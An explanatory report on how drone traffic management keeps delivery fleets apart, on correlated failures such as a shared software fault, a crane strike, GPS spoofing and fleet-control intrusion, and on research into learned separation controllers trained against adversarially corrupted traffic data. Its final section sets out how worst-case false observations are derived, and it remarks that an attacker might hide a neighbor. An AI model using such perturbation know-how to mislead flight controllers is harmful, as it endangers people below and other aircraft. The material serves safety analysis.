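# Security risks of AI-driven drone fleets in shared urban airspace

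## How is drone traffic over a city kept apart?

Drone traffic management is a set of automated services through which drone operators share flight plans and avoid one another. Americans usually call it UTM, short for unmanned aircraft system traffic management, and its European counterpart is called U-space. These services support small drones that fly low over suburbs and cities, in the United States mostly below 400 feet (about 120 meters), and often beyond visual line of sight, where no one on the ground watches the aircraft directly. Air traffic controllers do not direct these flights. According to *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, an overview by the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, operators manage their own flights within the agency's limits and coordinate through networked software rather than by voice.

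The arrangement works as long as each drone roughly follows the flight plan its operator filed. Some drones will not, because a part fails, an attacker feeds a receiver false signals, an operator cuts corners, or the software that flies the aircraft makes an error. A deviating drone is one that leaves or ignores its approved plan, whatever the cause. How dangerous it is depends a good deal on how the other drones around it stay apart.

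### Who flies, and how much

Parcels and takeaway food make up the most visible traffic. Amazon says its Prime Air service flies from 11 American sites, each covering about 175 square miles, makes thousands of deliveries a day, and will expand sixfold to nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026 (Greenawalt, 2026, *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*). Amazon set this target without disclosing the infrastructure it would take (PPC Land, 2026). Google-owned Wing, which delivers for Walmart, opened in Memphis in November (Koetsier, 2026, *Wing And Walmart Bring Drone Delivery To Memphis*). Uber Eats customers around Houston can now choose delivery by Zipline, another drone company, and the two companies want to reach a million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Uber Eats Begins Zipline Drone Deliveries in Houston Area*).

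Walsh's (2026) *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* reported in late November that Zipline had asked the FAA to approve up to 130,000 deliveries a day across Phoenix and Tucson. This request is a more concrete sign of where drone traffic is going than an announced target. For comparison, an FAA official put all drone flights in American airspace in 2024 at 38 million, more than 16 million of them commercial, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Leaders Tell XPONENTIAL 2026* (2026). That is about 104,000 flights a day nationwide, which is below the ceiling Zipline requested for two metropolitan areas.

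Other users are fewer but have more at stake in each flight. In London, Apian's drones have carried 13,000 items for the National Health Service and spent two years flying blood samples between Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals, according to DroneXL's *Apian Drones Flew 13,000 NHS Items. One Render Shows the Blood Route* (2026). Another operator, Matternet, has since added Great Ormond Street Hospital to the network. Police and fire services send drones to emergencies, sometimes ahead of the first patrol car, and the FAA has been streamlining the waivers they need, according to McNabb (2025) in *FAA Chief Operating Officer ATC Highlights Public Safety Drone Advancements*. Utilities use drones to inspect power lines, pipes and bridges, flying close to the structure and occasionally inside it, where the radio link may drop out.

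Rival drone fleets already share airspace in two suburbs of Dallas, Little Elm and Wylie. Flytrex, a food delivery company, and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries there in overlapping airspace in January and February 2026. Both fleets flew on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day, and in Wylie a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the center of Flytrex's operations. All of this comes from a Flytrex press release, which sUAS News published as *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). The release also reports "zero airspace conflicts", a phrase that needs explaining.

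Traffic is still light. Eight thousand deliveries over 31 days is about 260 a day, so each suburb saw perhaps a dozen an hour. But the larger plans depend on the same method. Wing dates the first American operational flights in shared airspace under UTM to June 2024, and by January 2026 the national trial had 17 service providers and operators. They fly under individual waivers and exemptions because the general American rule for flight beyond line of sight is not yet in place; Aviation Week's *Waypoint* still described it as "upcoming" in November.

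### One parcel flight, from order to landing

When someone in Wylie orders lunch from Flytrex, the company coordinates with Wing through software rather than by phone. Both companies' software follows a common protocol, F3548-21, which the standards body ASTM International published in 2021 as *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability*.

Before the flight, Flytrex's service supplier (USS), the software service that files plans and exchanges them with other suppliers, turns the route into an operational intent. This is a chain of touching or overlapping blocks of airspace, each with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time. ASTM calls them 4D volumes because they cover three dimensions of space and one of time. A drone that flies more precisely can have narrower blocks, which leaves more room for other traffic. In ASTM's example,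 the width reflects the combined error in defining the path, in following it, and in the drone's estimate of its own position. Uncertain winds and a late departure also lengthen the time each block covers.

When suppliers share blocks rather than a bare route, only the supplier that draws the blocks needs to understand how the drone handles, and every other supplier can stay out of them. However, Wing has to trust that Flytrex's blocks are the right size, because Wing's software cannot independently check them.

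Next, the supplier checks who else will be nearby by querying the discovery and synchronization service (DSS), a shared directory. For each plan, the directory holds only an approximate location and the contact details of the supplier that manages it. InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, the documentation of an open-source version, describes a design in which the details of operations never enter the directory, which protects the privacy of operators and their customers. Searching by approximate location finds every real overlap but sometimes also flags a plan that is merely close. Flytrex's supplier then asks Wing's supplier directly for the exact blocks.

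Strategic conflict detection then compares the plans. Two plans conflict if a block of one and a block of the other share at least one point in space and their time ranges overlap. Where the regulator forbids such overlaps, the plan with lower priority has to give way, and if the priorities are equal, the plan filed first stands. ASTM deliberately does not prescribe how a supplier should find a free route. The supplier may shift the path or delay the departure, and if nothing works, the delivery drone does not take off.

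This procedure has a gap because Wing might file a new plan while Flytrex's supplier is still checking the old ones. To prevent this problem, the directory gives every plan a version number, a unique value that changes whenever the plan does. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025), a simulation study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, explains that a supplier must prove it checked against the current plans and must start again if any were added or changed in the meantime. When many suppliers file at once, the repeated checks can add up to a serious delay. Once the check succeeds, the plan counts as accepted.

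When the drone is ready, Flytrex's staff or software activates the plan and the drone takes off. Someone must then check its conformance, meaning that it stays inside its blocks. In the method ASTM describes, the supplier compares a stream of position reports from the drone's own system with the filed blocks, and a gap in the reports longer than a set time counts as a failure to conform. For an inspection flight inside a transmission tower, where no signal gets out, the standard allows a person to confirm the position by eye if the authority has approved the method. After the drone lands, Flytrex ends the operation and its supplier deletes the plan from the network.

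No one outside Flytrex steers the drone at any point. Commercial UAV News describes the American model as cooperative rather than directive, and as dependent on aircraft making themselves electronically visible. Even when a notice closes part of the airspace, which ASTM calls a constraint, the supplier has to pass the notice on to operators, who are responsible for obeying it.

### The states of a flight

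Every plan in the network has exactly one state at a time. ASTM defines five, two of them for flights that have gone wrong.

| State | What it means | What other operators have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has checked the plan against the others and shared it | Blocks with no forbidden overlap |
| Activated | The drone is inside its blocks, in the air or about to be | The same blocks, now in use |
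| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its blocks, its position reports have stopped, or the operator tried to activate too early or too late | The original blocks plus extra ones for where the drone may go |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan | Only the extra blocks |
| Ended | The operator has finished with the plan or given it up | Nothing; the plan is gone |

A nonconforming flight can recover. In ASTM's example, drone A drifts out of its blocks, and its supplier adds a temporary block around the area where it expects A to be. Nobody checks this block for overlaps first, because it is meant to show what is actually happening. The block overlaps drone B's plan, so B's supplier receives a notice. It may ask for A's live position, which may not be available, and takes whatever action it thinks necessary. When A is back inside a checked plan, the temporary block disappears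 and both flights continue.

In the second case, A does not return to conformance. The flight's status changes to "contingent" when its supplier or operator declares it or a timer expires, and after that it can change only to "ended". Jessen's simulation allowed 60 seconds between loss of conformance and the change to contingent. If A is flying a known emergency route, the new blocks of airspace can fit that route fairly closely. If the operator has lost all control, the blocks have to cover the whole area the drone could still reach. With enough battery left to fly five kilometers, that is a circle of nearly 80 square kilometers.

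Exchanging messages has no effect on a drone that has strayed. The other operators, who did nothing wrong, have to keep out of its way. They must plan new flights around the extra blocks of airspace, and if one of their drones is already inside those blocks, they must reroute it or dodge.

The live alerts are also optional. They belong to a role called conformance monitoring for situational awareness, which a supplier doesn't have to offer to comply with F3548-21. According to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, a report by the Mid-Atlantic Aviation Partnership, a drone test organization at Virginia Tech, names strategic conflict detection and aggregate conformance monitoring as two services that the American project put into operation. Aggregate conformance monitoring tracks how well an operator keeps to its plans over time. It can reveal that a fleet repeatedly draws its blocks too small, but it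 doesn't alert pilots to a stray drone in real time.

### Three layers, and what each takes for granted

Comparing plans is the first of three defenses. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026), a paper on radio links between drones, lists them in their usual order: strategic deconfliction before a conflict arises, tactical separation in flight, and onboard collision avoidance as the last resort.

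Strategic deconfliction removes overlaps between flight plans before take-off, or at least well before the aircraft would meet. It depends on the other aircraft having a plan in the network and following it. When both conditions hold, it is very effective. ASTM estimates that it cuts the probability of a midair collision by a factor of 100 to 1,000, depending mainly on how often flights go off plan and how many take part.

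Tactical separation means changing speed or path in flight to keep a safe distance. It doesn't require the other drone's filed plan, but it does require that drone's current position, heading and speed, and preferably what it will do in the next few seconds. This short-term intent is hard to obtain. Aircraft can broadcast their position by ADS-B, a system from conventional aviation, and drones have Remote ID, a signal that reports their identity and position, but *Intent-First Aerial V2V* points out that neither was made to express short-term intent. F3548-21 does not cover tactical conflicts.

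Detect and avoid is the last layer, in which the drone senses another aircraft nearby and maneuvers away. This layer depends least on the other aircraft's cooperation. A drone with cameras or radar can avoid an aircraft that has not filed a flight plan or reported its position, as long as the sensor detects it early enough and it does not turn into the drone's escape path. If the drone relies on broadcasts to sense other aircraft, it cannot detect one that isn't transmitting.

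In the American trial, the three layers protect drones from one another less than they appear to. The FAA requires every operator to have a way of avoiding crewed aircraft, either human observers or a detect-and-avoid system that the agency has evaluated, but for collisions between drones it points to the planning services. Communication between the layers is also patchy. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FAA had not identified specific steps toward two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. Over Little Elm, Flytrex and Wing therefore rely mainly on the first layer to keep their drones apart, and that layer depends most on everybody keeping to the plan.

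### What "AI-driven" means for a fleet

People mostly don't fly these drones by hand. ASTM's standard provides for "operator's automation", software that does what staff would otherwise do before, during and after a flight, so a flight plan can go from filing to activation without human involvement. Much of that software is ordinary code. Checking whether two blocks of airspace overlap, for example, is a geometry problem that doesn't require a neural network.

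Trained models are better suited to perception, where they pick out wires, people and other aircraft in sensor data. They also help with landing and drop-off decisions, such as whether a yard is clear enough for a parcel. Routing and dispatch (which drone takes which order, from which base, by which path) can combine conventional optimization with learned predictions of demand, wind or battery life. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a system uses trained models or written rules. Amazon advertises a detect-and-avoid system with which its drones "independently monitor airspace and make real-time safety decisions", but trained models, written rules or a mixture could all do this. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because an engineer can read a written rule and work out what it will do in a case nobody tested.

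Researchers have built learned controllers to decide how drones should pass one another. A learned controller is flight or separation software whose behavior comes from training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the software improves by trial and error against a score. The Dallas network does not depend on such controllers; it keeps fleets apart by comparing filed plans. But the ASTM standard leaves the search for a free route to each supplier, so a supplier could already use a trained model for that search without breaking the standard. In CANSO's *Managing risk in controlled airspace*, Andres Van Swalm, the chief executive of Unifly, which sells drone traffic software, argues for introducing AI slowly. Van Swalm wants a clear scope, thorough validation and human oversight wherever AI detects or resolves conflicts, and especially wants systems whose decisions can be explained.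 This is one vendor's opinion about what should happen, and it gives little indication of how much AI such systems contain today.

### What "zero conflicts" counts

Flytrex's Dallas announcement states that the system deconflicted every operational intent, with no airspace conflicts. Under F3548-21, a conflict is an overlap between two operational intents, which are filed flight plans. Where the rules forbid overlaps, a supplier may not activate a plan that has one, so a correctly working system will always produce zero conflicts. It could have produced zero even on a day when a drone strayed into another drone's planned airspace, because filed plans don't include unplanned deviations.

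Judging the flights themselves would require the share of flight time that the drones spent inside their blocks, the number of times they left, and the smallest distance between two aircraft. The announcement gives none of these figures. It does show that two competitors' computers coordinated who would fly where thousands of times, without manual help, while daily traffic more than tripled between January and February. But at a dozen deliveries an hour per suburb, chance alone would probably have kept most of the drones apart.

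Even a drone in good standing may sometimes leave the blocks of airspace in its flight plan. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, a NASA study by Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), gives 95% as the typical minimum level of conformance. If that is a share of flight time, a ten-minute flight may spend half a minute outside its blocks. The researchers consider this manageable because an extra buffer between plans can bring the remaining risk close to zero, and their model assumes that two flights with valid plans never collide. A flight that leaves its plan for good is a bigger problem. Its remaining blocks no longer show where the drone is, so checking plans against them does not protect the other flights it meets, even if those flights keep to their own plans.

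The count doesn't include drones outside the network, and ASTM explicitly excludes them from the standard. The FAA has certified more than 500,000 remote pilots, according to Autonomy Global. Many of them fly within sight of their aircraft and don't need to join a scheme for long-range deliveries, but a real estate photographer's drone over Wylie shares the same airspace as a drone delivering lunch.

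## What could make part of a fleet leave its routes?

A failed motor takes one drone off its route, but a faulty software release can take every drone an operator has in the air off route within the same hour. Either way, the traffic system relies on the other drones to keep clear, which is manageable when one drone strays and much harder when twenty do. The number of drones a cause can affect at once is therefore a better guide to the danger than whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

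Independent faults rarely coincide. Suppose, for illustration, that ten drones are over a district and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving its plan. If their faults are independent, three or more will be off plan together about once in eight million such situations. If instead one in a hundred of each drone's faults comes from something all ten share, such as a map or a software version, all ten will stray together about once in 100,000 situations. That is more than eighty times as often as three or more would by coincidence, even though each drone is as reliable as before. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, and it worries them because a backup doesn't help if it fails for the same reason as the thing it backs up.

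| Cause | Assumption that fails | Drones that deviate together |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or damage on one drone | The drone can fly the plan its operator filed | One |
| False or lost satellite positions | Each drone's computed position is right | Every drone in the district that depends on satellite positions, whoever operates it |
| Error in shared software or a shared map | Drones fail independently, and the filed route is clear | All drones on one route, or up to an operator's whole fleet |
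| Intrusion into a fleet control system | Commands come from the operator | Every drone the system can command, including those still on the ground |
| Operator who ignores the system | Everyone files a plan and keeps to it | One drone, or all of that operator's flights |

### Cables in the backyard

On November 20, 2026, an Amazon MK30, a six-propeller delivery drone weighing about 83 pounds, dropped a bottle of shampoo in a backyard in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. As it climbed away, it clipped a cable, lost a propeller, and wobbled into a neighbor's garage, tearing up the shingles (Kimmins, 2026, *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*). Amazon reported no injuries and called such incidents extremely rare, citing nearly 6,000 deliveries a day.

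Early reports disagreed about what kind of cable the drone hit. Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, and Daleo (2026), in *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident’s Garage*, wrote of power lines. The local television station identified a fiber-optic cable, in a report by Javed and Schwartz (2026), *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. Both versions seem to be partly right. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*, an entry in a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports, describes a drone that hit the fiber-optic cable first and became tangled in power lines as it came down. The utility, DTE Energy, then briefly cut power to the nearby home so that the drone could be removed from the lines.

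The FAA has opened an investigation. Daleo reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, was still deciding on November 23 whether to do the same, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that both agencies are investigating. For now, the account of what happened comes from a resident, Amazon and reporters.

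About a year earlier, on November 18, 2025, another MK30 had clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, also while lifting off after a backyard delivery. This one landed under control with some propeller damage. The NTSB classed the incident as a "non-action event" and left it to the FAA, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

Each of these accidents took one drone off its plan, and neither affected other air traffic. It is less clear whether each had a cause specific to that drone. Suburbs are full of wires, so two strikes in a year could be chance. But if the MK30's sensors are poor at detecting a thin overhead cable during a climb, every MK30 has that weakness, and the strikes happen one at a time only because the drones visit different backyards. The published accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

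The Waco drone made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone switches from forward to vertical flight, scans its surroundings with onboard sensors and lands in a clear spot. FLYING lists the triggers as unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic and, in rare instances, several system failures at once. This is a sensible response for one damaged drone, but weather affects many drones at the same time. A sudden squall could make all the MK30s in a district leave the routes that other operators can see and look for somewhere to land, even though every drone is working correctly.

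The maneuver has also led to mishaps. In February 2025, at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, staff put a cart in the delivery area to test how an MK30 would respond, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above it. The flight ended with substantial damage to the MK30, and the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classes the accident as a collision with terrain or an object.

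### A crane that was not on the map

On the morning of October 1, 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive, reproduces the investigators' factual report on the first strike. Amazon's ground crew normally scanned the area for obstacles in the morning and again about midday. That day they scanned at 6:58 and found no obstacles. The crane had arrived on site at 5:30, but its crew didn't raise it until between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49, a drone on a route planned for about 200 feet above the ground hit the boom, which the crane operator estimated reached about 197 feet. The operator stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone hit. The companion record in NTSB Reports puts that strike at about 9:58.

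The cause was a shared mistaken belief that the filed route was clear, not a fault in a machine. Flight data show the first drone at its planned height about 150 feet short of the crane, so a supplier checking its conformance would have found nothing wrong until it crashed. The blocks that operators exchange don't describe cranes, so a drone can hit one while following its plan exactly.

The first drone took about a minute and 40 seconds to fly from its base to the crane. If the second flew the same route at the same speed, it left around 9:56, some seven minutes after the first had stopped recording data. That would mean Amazon sent the second drone down the same route after the first was lost.

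Investigators established the times, the scans and the collisions, but the factual report gives no probable cause. It also leaves a discrepancy unresolved, because the crane operator thought both drones struck at 150 to 165 feet, well below the first drone's last recorded height. The second drone descended from about 200 feet to 60 feet before contact with it ended, and FLYING notes that the descent may have happened before or after it hit the boom.

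Amazon's own review found no problem with the drones or their technology, and the company said it would change its procedures to account for moving obstacles, according to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, saw evidence of "a systemic problem" in the same two crashes. Both can be right, because each drone may have worked as its engineers intended in an operation that could leave a new obstacle unnoticed for five hours on a route that several drones used. Amazon's explanation leaves open why neither drone's onboard sensors kept it away from the boom. The day after the crashes, the company said it would resume deliveries near Phoenix on October 3, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

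### An altitude error in an update

The clearest case of a shared software fault happened at Amazon's test range in Pendleton. Shortly before 10 a.m. on December 16, 2024, an MK30 drone was coming in to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal, reports that the drones' software had registered a landing while they were still in the air.

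The NTSB gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight, according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. How the update produced the false altitude is less certain. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the new software made the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance to the ground, more prone to error in rain, and that the drones were flying through light rain. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

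Whether older hardware would have prevented the crashes is also disputed. The MK30's predecessor had two metal prongs underneath that pushed in when the drone touched the ground, but the MK30 has none. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the older drone accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. At 217 feet, neither prong would have been pushed in, so a mistaken lidar reading alone would not have registered as a landing. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the missing sensors. It is plausible that the prongs would have prevented the crashes, but this is an inference, since the older drone was not involved.

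The traffic system is built to handle a drone that fails independently of the others. But a software fault is present in every drone that runs the software, and it takes effect when the drones meet the condition that triggers it. At Pendleton, two drones met that condition within four minutes. The same applies to errors in a trained flight controller, since an operator would normally copy one model to every drone of a type.

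Amazon makes nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day. Its MK30 drone cruises at about 67 miles an hour and delivers up to 7.5 miles away, so the longest round trips take roughly a quarter of an hour. If the flights are spread evenly over twelve hours, at most about 125 of Amazon's drones are in the air at one time across the United States, or about 11 for each of its 11 sites. Zipline wants permission to make 130,000 deliveries a day in Arizona, which by the same calculation would put about 2,700 drones in the air at once over Phoenix and Tucson. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because Zipline's flight times will differ, but a shared fault could affect far more drones at that scale.

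Amazon has already grounded a working fleet because its drones shared a weakness. Early in 2025 it suspended commercial deliveries because dust around Phoenix could interfere with the drones' altitude sensors, though the company said this would cause a wrong reading only in "extremely rare cases". The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on March 12, and flights resumed in April.

### Five hundred drones over a lake

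The largest recent example of one operator's drones failing together comes from a light show, which is very different from parcel delivery. On December 21, 2024, Sky Elements was flying 500 drones in a holiday show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, when several lost control and descended rapidly. One struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

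Five minutes before the show, five drones failed to accept their launch data, and the crew restarted the whole fleet of 500, which appeared to solve the problem, according to WDBO's *NTSB report reveals what led to Lake Eola drone show mishap*. Investigators later found that the file containing the launch parameters had not gone out to the drones properly and that the whole show was out of line by 7 degrees, DroneXL (2025) reported. According to the preliminary findings, the restart and the faulty transmission happened close together, but the findings don't establish that one caused the other.

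If the 7-degree error was a rotation of the whole display, a drone 100 meters from the pivot would have been about 12 meters out of place. When every drone turns or shifts by the same amount, the distances between them stay the same. Collisions become likely when only some of the drones have the wrong data, or when the whole group moves toward something that hasn't shifted with it. At a show, that may be the audience. Over a city, it could be another company's drones, which have the correct reference and no warning that a dozen delivery drones are flying 12 meters to the left of their routes.

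### False or lost satellite positions

None of the accidents so far involved interference with satellite navigation, but it is a concern because of how small drones find their position. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) divides a drone's weak points into communication, navigation, perception and software. On navigation, it notes that most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow a route, stay inside a permitted area and return home. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, which leaves them open to manipulation.

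Jamming drowns out the real positioning signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Spoofing is harder for the traffic system to handle, because a drone that has lost its position can detect the loss and start an emergency procedure, whereas a drone with a false position keeps flying along the wrong path. Its supplier normally relies on the drone's own position reports, so the flight can appear to be inside its blocks while it is somewhere else, and other operators get no warning.

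A false or missing GPS signal affects the receivers within range, whichever company operates them. Parcel drones from competing fleets could go astray along with a hospital courier and a police drone, while the same operators' drones across town flew normally. Within the affected area, fleets with independent ways to check their position might stay on their routes while others deviate. Some drones have inertial sensors, which track movement from a known starting point, and Sharifi and colleagues consider these critical when GPS fails. Cameras may help too.

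Interference with the radio link between drone and operator has a different effect. A drone that loses its link may hover, return home or land, depending on how its autopilot is set up, according to the survey. Any of these is reasonable for one drone, but if links fail across a district, some drones will stop in mid-air, others will turn back against the traffic behind them, and others will descend, all within the same minute. Returning home also normally depends on GPS, so a disturbance that affects both the link and the satellite signal removes that fallback too.

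Drones can leave their routes without an attack, because tall buildings can block or reflect satellite signals and solar storms can degrade them. For deliberate interference, the survey by Sharifi and colleagues cites experiments and real-world demonstrations in which commercial multicopters lost their link or went into emergency modes. These results are good evidence that the effect is real, but much weaker evidence of how a mixed fleet of large delivery drones would behave. Sharifi and colleagues also criticize jamming studies for using such different conditions and measures that their results are hard to compare. There is no dependable figure for the share of a city's drones that one disturbance would divert.

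### Someone else in the control system

An operator's fleet control system assigns each drone its route, and the drones carry out its commands as the operator's own. An intruder who gained control of the system could in principle divert every drone connected to it and launch others from their pads. This is the only cause that could put additional drones into the air.

In their survey, Sharifi and colleagues describe attacks in which someone intercepts a drone's communications and alters the commands. An attack on a single radio link affects the drone using that link, but an attack on connections shared by the fleet could affect more. The survey's list of exposed communications includes remote software updates and the links between control stations and traffic service suppliers. At Pendleton, a flawed update from the company's own engineers brought down two drones in four minutes, and a malicious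 update would reach as many drones as a legitimate one.

Conformance would be a poor guide in such a case. Whoever controls the fleet may also control the plans it files, so a hijacked drone could stay neatly inside blocks that its real operator never approved. (False Remote ID messages and attacks on the planning services are separate threats, since they can mislead other operators without moving a single drone off its route.)

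Intruders in general have become better equipped. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted intrusions, and the FBI warned about them in December.

These warnings about computer systems in general are relevant to how much effort an attack on a drone fleet would take, because a fleet control system is also networked software. They are not evidence that anyone has attacked drones.

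None of the accidents described here was an attack on a delivery fleet, as far as investigators have established. The Arizona drones hit a crane, a software update brought down the Oregon drones, and the Orlando drones were performing in a show. The Michigan case is still open, but everything reported about it points to a cable.

That is only partly reassuring, because the accident record is mostly about drones that stopped flying. The drones at Pendleton would have fallen for about four seconds, and the one in Huntington Woods got only as far as the neighbor's garage. Other traffic has little time to run into a drone that comes down so quickly, and the main danger is to people underneath. Spoofing or a takeover could leave many drones in the air and off their planned routes until their batteries ran low, and none of these investigations covers such a case.

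### Operators who ignore the system

A company can also take its drones off plan by choice or through carelessness. It might launch without filing a plan, fly a shorter route than the one it filed, or draw its blocks of airspace too small because smaller blocks are easier to fit between other operators' blocks. The traffic system can do little to physically prevent this. A supplier can refuse to activate a plan, but the drone can still take off.

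A company that routinely takes shortcuts off its assigned routes could put its entire daily traffic outside the scheme, whereas a hobbyist who does the same adds only one unexpected drone. The problem would also last longer than most faults. Engineers try to fix a software error once drones start falling, but the company has no such reason to stop using a shortcut that saves two minutes per delivery and has not yet caused a collision.

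None of the accidents above involved a delivery company that knowingly ignored its filed plans, but accident reports are unlikely to reveal one. When a drone hit a cable in Waco, the federal safety board considered the event too minor to investigate, and the FAA began its inquiry after Amazon reported the collision. If a drone cuts through another operator's airspace and delivers its parcel on time, there is no wreckage to examine, and the company that broke the rules is also the one best placed to report the flight.

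## How do AI flight controllers act when their picture of the traffic is false?

When one operator's drone crosses another's airspace, nearby drones have to keep clear of it, and in some designs a neural network decides how. In simulation, these networks keep drones apart very reliably when they receive correct positions. With extra training, they also tolerate errors of tens of meters, as long as correct positions keep arriving in between. There is much less evidence about how drones behave when they receive false positions for minutes at a time or encounter a drone unlike any in their training.

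### What the network observes and what earns it points

In a common design, the drone stays on a fixed route and the network controls only its speed. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this design. The network receives the position, heading, speed, distance to the destination and last speed command of its own drone and of up to five neighbors within 500 meters. It then slows the drone by 2.57 meters per second (5 knots), holds its speed, or speeds it up by the same amount.

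The network learns when to slow down from the points it gains or loses after each action over two million simulated steps, not from written rules. It loses a small amount when a neighbor is closer than 500 meters, and the penalty rises to 0.08 points at 100 meters. Inside 100 meters, which the researchers count as a near midair collision, it loses another full point. It also loses a little for changing speed, which discourages the drone from repeatedly speeding up and braking. Meanwhile, a second part of the network, the critic, learns to predict how many points will follow from any traffic situation. This prediction is called the situation's value.

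During training, every neighboring drone runs a copy of the same network. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), which describes a similar controller for urban air traffic, explains that each aircraft learns from its own viewpoint, and that the others' behavior affects its learning only through what happens next and the rewards that follow. If the neighbors always slow down at a merge, the network may come to depend on it. Zongo and colleagues point out that because separation depends on both aircraft, the training signal can't distinguish a drone's contribution to a safe passage from its neighbor's.

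Some designs also leave out part of the traffic. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated two delivery fleets of ten drones each over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Each drone considers only the aircraft that will reach the next merge or crossing before it does. This simplifies the decision and works if every drone behind gives way. But even with perfect position data, a drone would not take into account a stray coming up from behind.

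### A false picture one time in three

Each drone learns where its neighbors are from their Remote ID broadcasts, and each drone gets the position it broadcasts from its own satellite receiver. Interference with satellite signals across an area can therefore falsify a drone's own position and those of all its neighbors at the same time.

Zongo and colleagues model false traffic data as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The drones try to collect points, and an imaginary adversary tries to make them lose points by changing what they observe. At each step, the adversary alters a drone's picture of the traffic with probability R; otherwise the drone receives the true picture. A corruption level of 35% therefore means that about 35% of the pictures a drone receives are false, not that 35% of the drones are affected. The adversary can shift every position by up to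 60 meters along each axis, every speed by up to 2 meters per second and every heading by up to 5 degrees. The position limit comes from satellite positioning errors measured in cities.

To train against the worst case, the researchers need the most damaging false picture within those limits. Finding it normally takes a search at every training step, but they derived a formula that gives an approximate answer directly, which is what "closed form" means. Write the true picture as a list of numbers S, and the critic's prediction as V(S). For a small change δ,

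V(S + δ) ≈ V(S) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the slope, or how fast the prediction changes when entry i changes. If entry i can move by at most κᵢ, the sum is lowest when every entry moves all the way to its limit, in whichever direction lowers the prediction:

δᵢ = −κᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

The predicted points then fall by Σ κᵢ|gᵢ|, so calculating the slopes once replaces the search. The error is at most (L/2) · Σ κᵢ², where L measures how quickly the slopes change. This bound is small for small disturbances, but 60 meters may not be small enough when a near miss begins at 100 meters. The formula also selects the picture that the critic rates worst, which will often be a false alarm that shows neighbors closer than they are. An attacker trying to cause a collision might prefer to hide a neighbor.

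The researchers first trained a network on true pictures of the traffic and froze a copy as a reference. They then trained the network further at corruption levels between 0 and 50%, with two extra penalties. One applied when the network decided differently on the true and false versions of the same situation, and the other when it drifted from the reference copy on true pictures. Both penalties were necessary, because with the first alone, near misses were frequent even without any disturbance, and with the second alone, performance fell sharply above about 50% corruption.

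The tests used BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, with drones modeled on Amazon's MK30. Two routes of about 10 kilometers crossed once and later merged. Drones entered each route at least 30 seconds apart, or 600 meters at cruising speed, so most conflicts should have arisen where the routes met. The baseline was a network trained only on true pictures of the traffic. Each result is an average over 100 simulated episodes.

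The two networks were about equally safe when their pictures of the traffic were true. The baseline had almost no near misses, defined as approaches within 100 meters, until roughly 25% of its pictures were false. Its near misses then rose quickly, reaching about 18 per episode at 95%. Extra training kept the robust network's near misses close to zero up to roughly 35% and limited them to about 5 per episode at 95%, about 70% fewer than the baseline. The paper calls the lowest rates a near-zero collision rate, but counting approaches within 100 meters is a stricter test than counting collisions.

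The researchers also prove that the expected loss of points grows at most in proportion to R. With their settings, the limit is 99 · R · Q · √(2B), where Q is the largest possible predicted score and B measures how differently the network decides when given true and false pictures. This limit is too loose to serve as a safety margin, because if B were 0.01, the limit at 35% corruption would be almost five times Q, which is more than a drone could lose.

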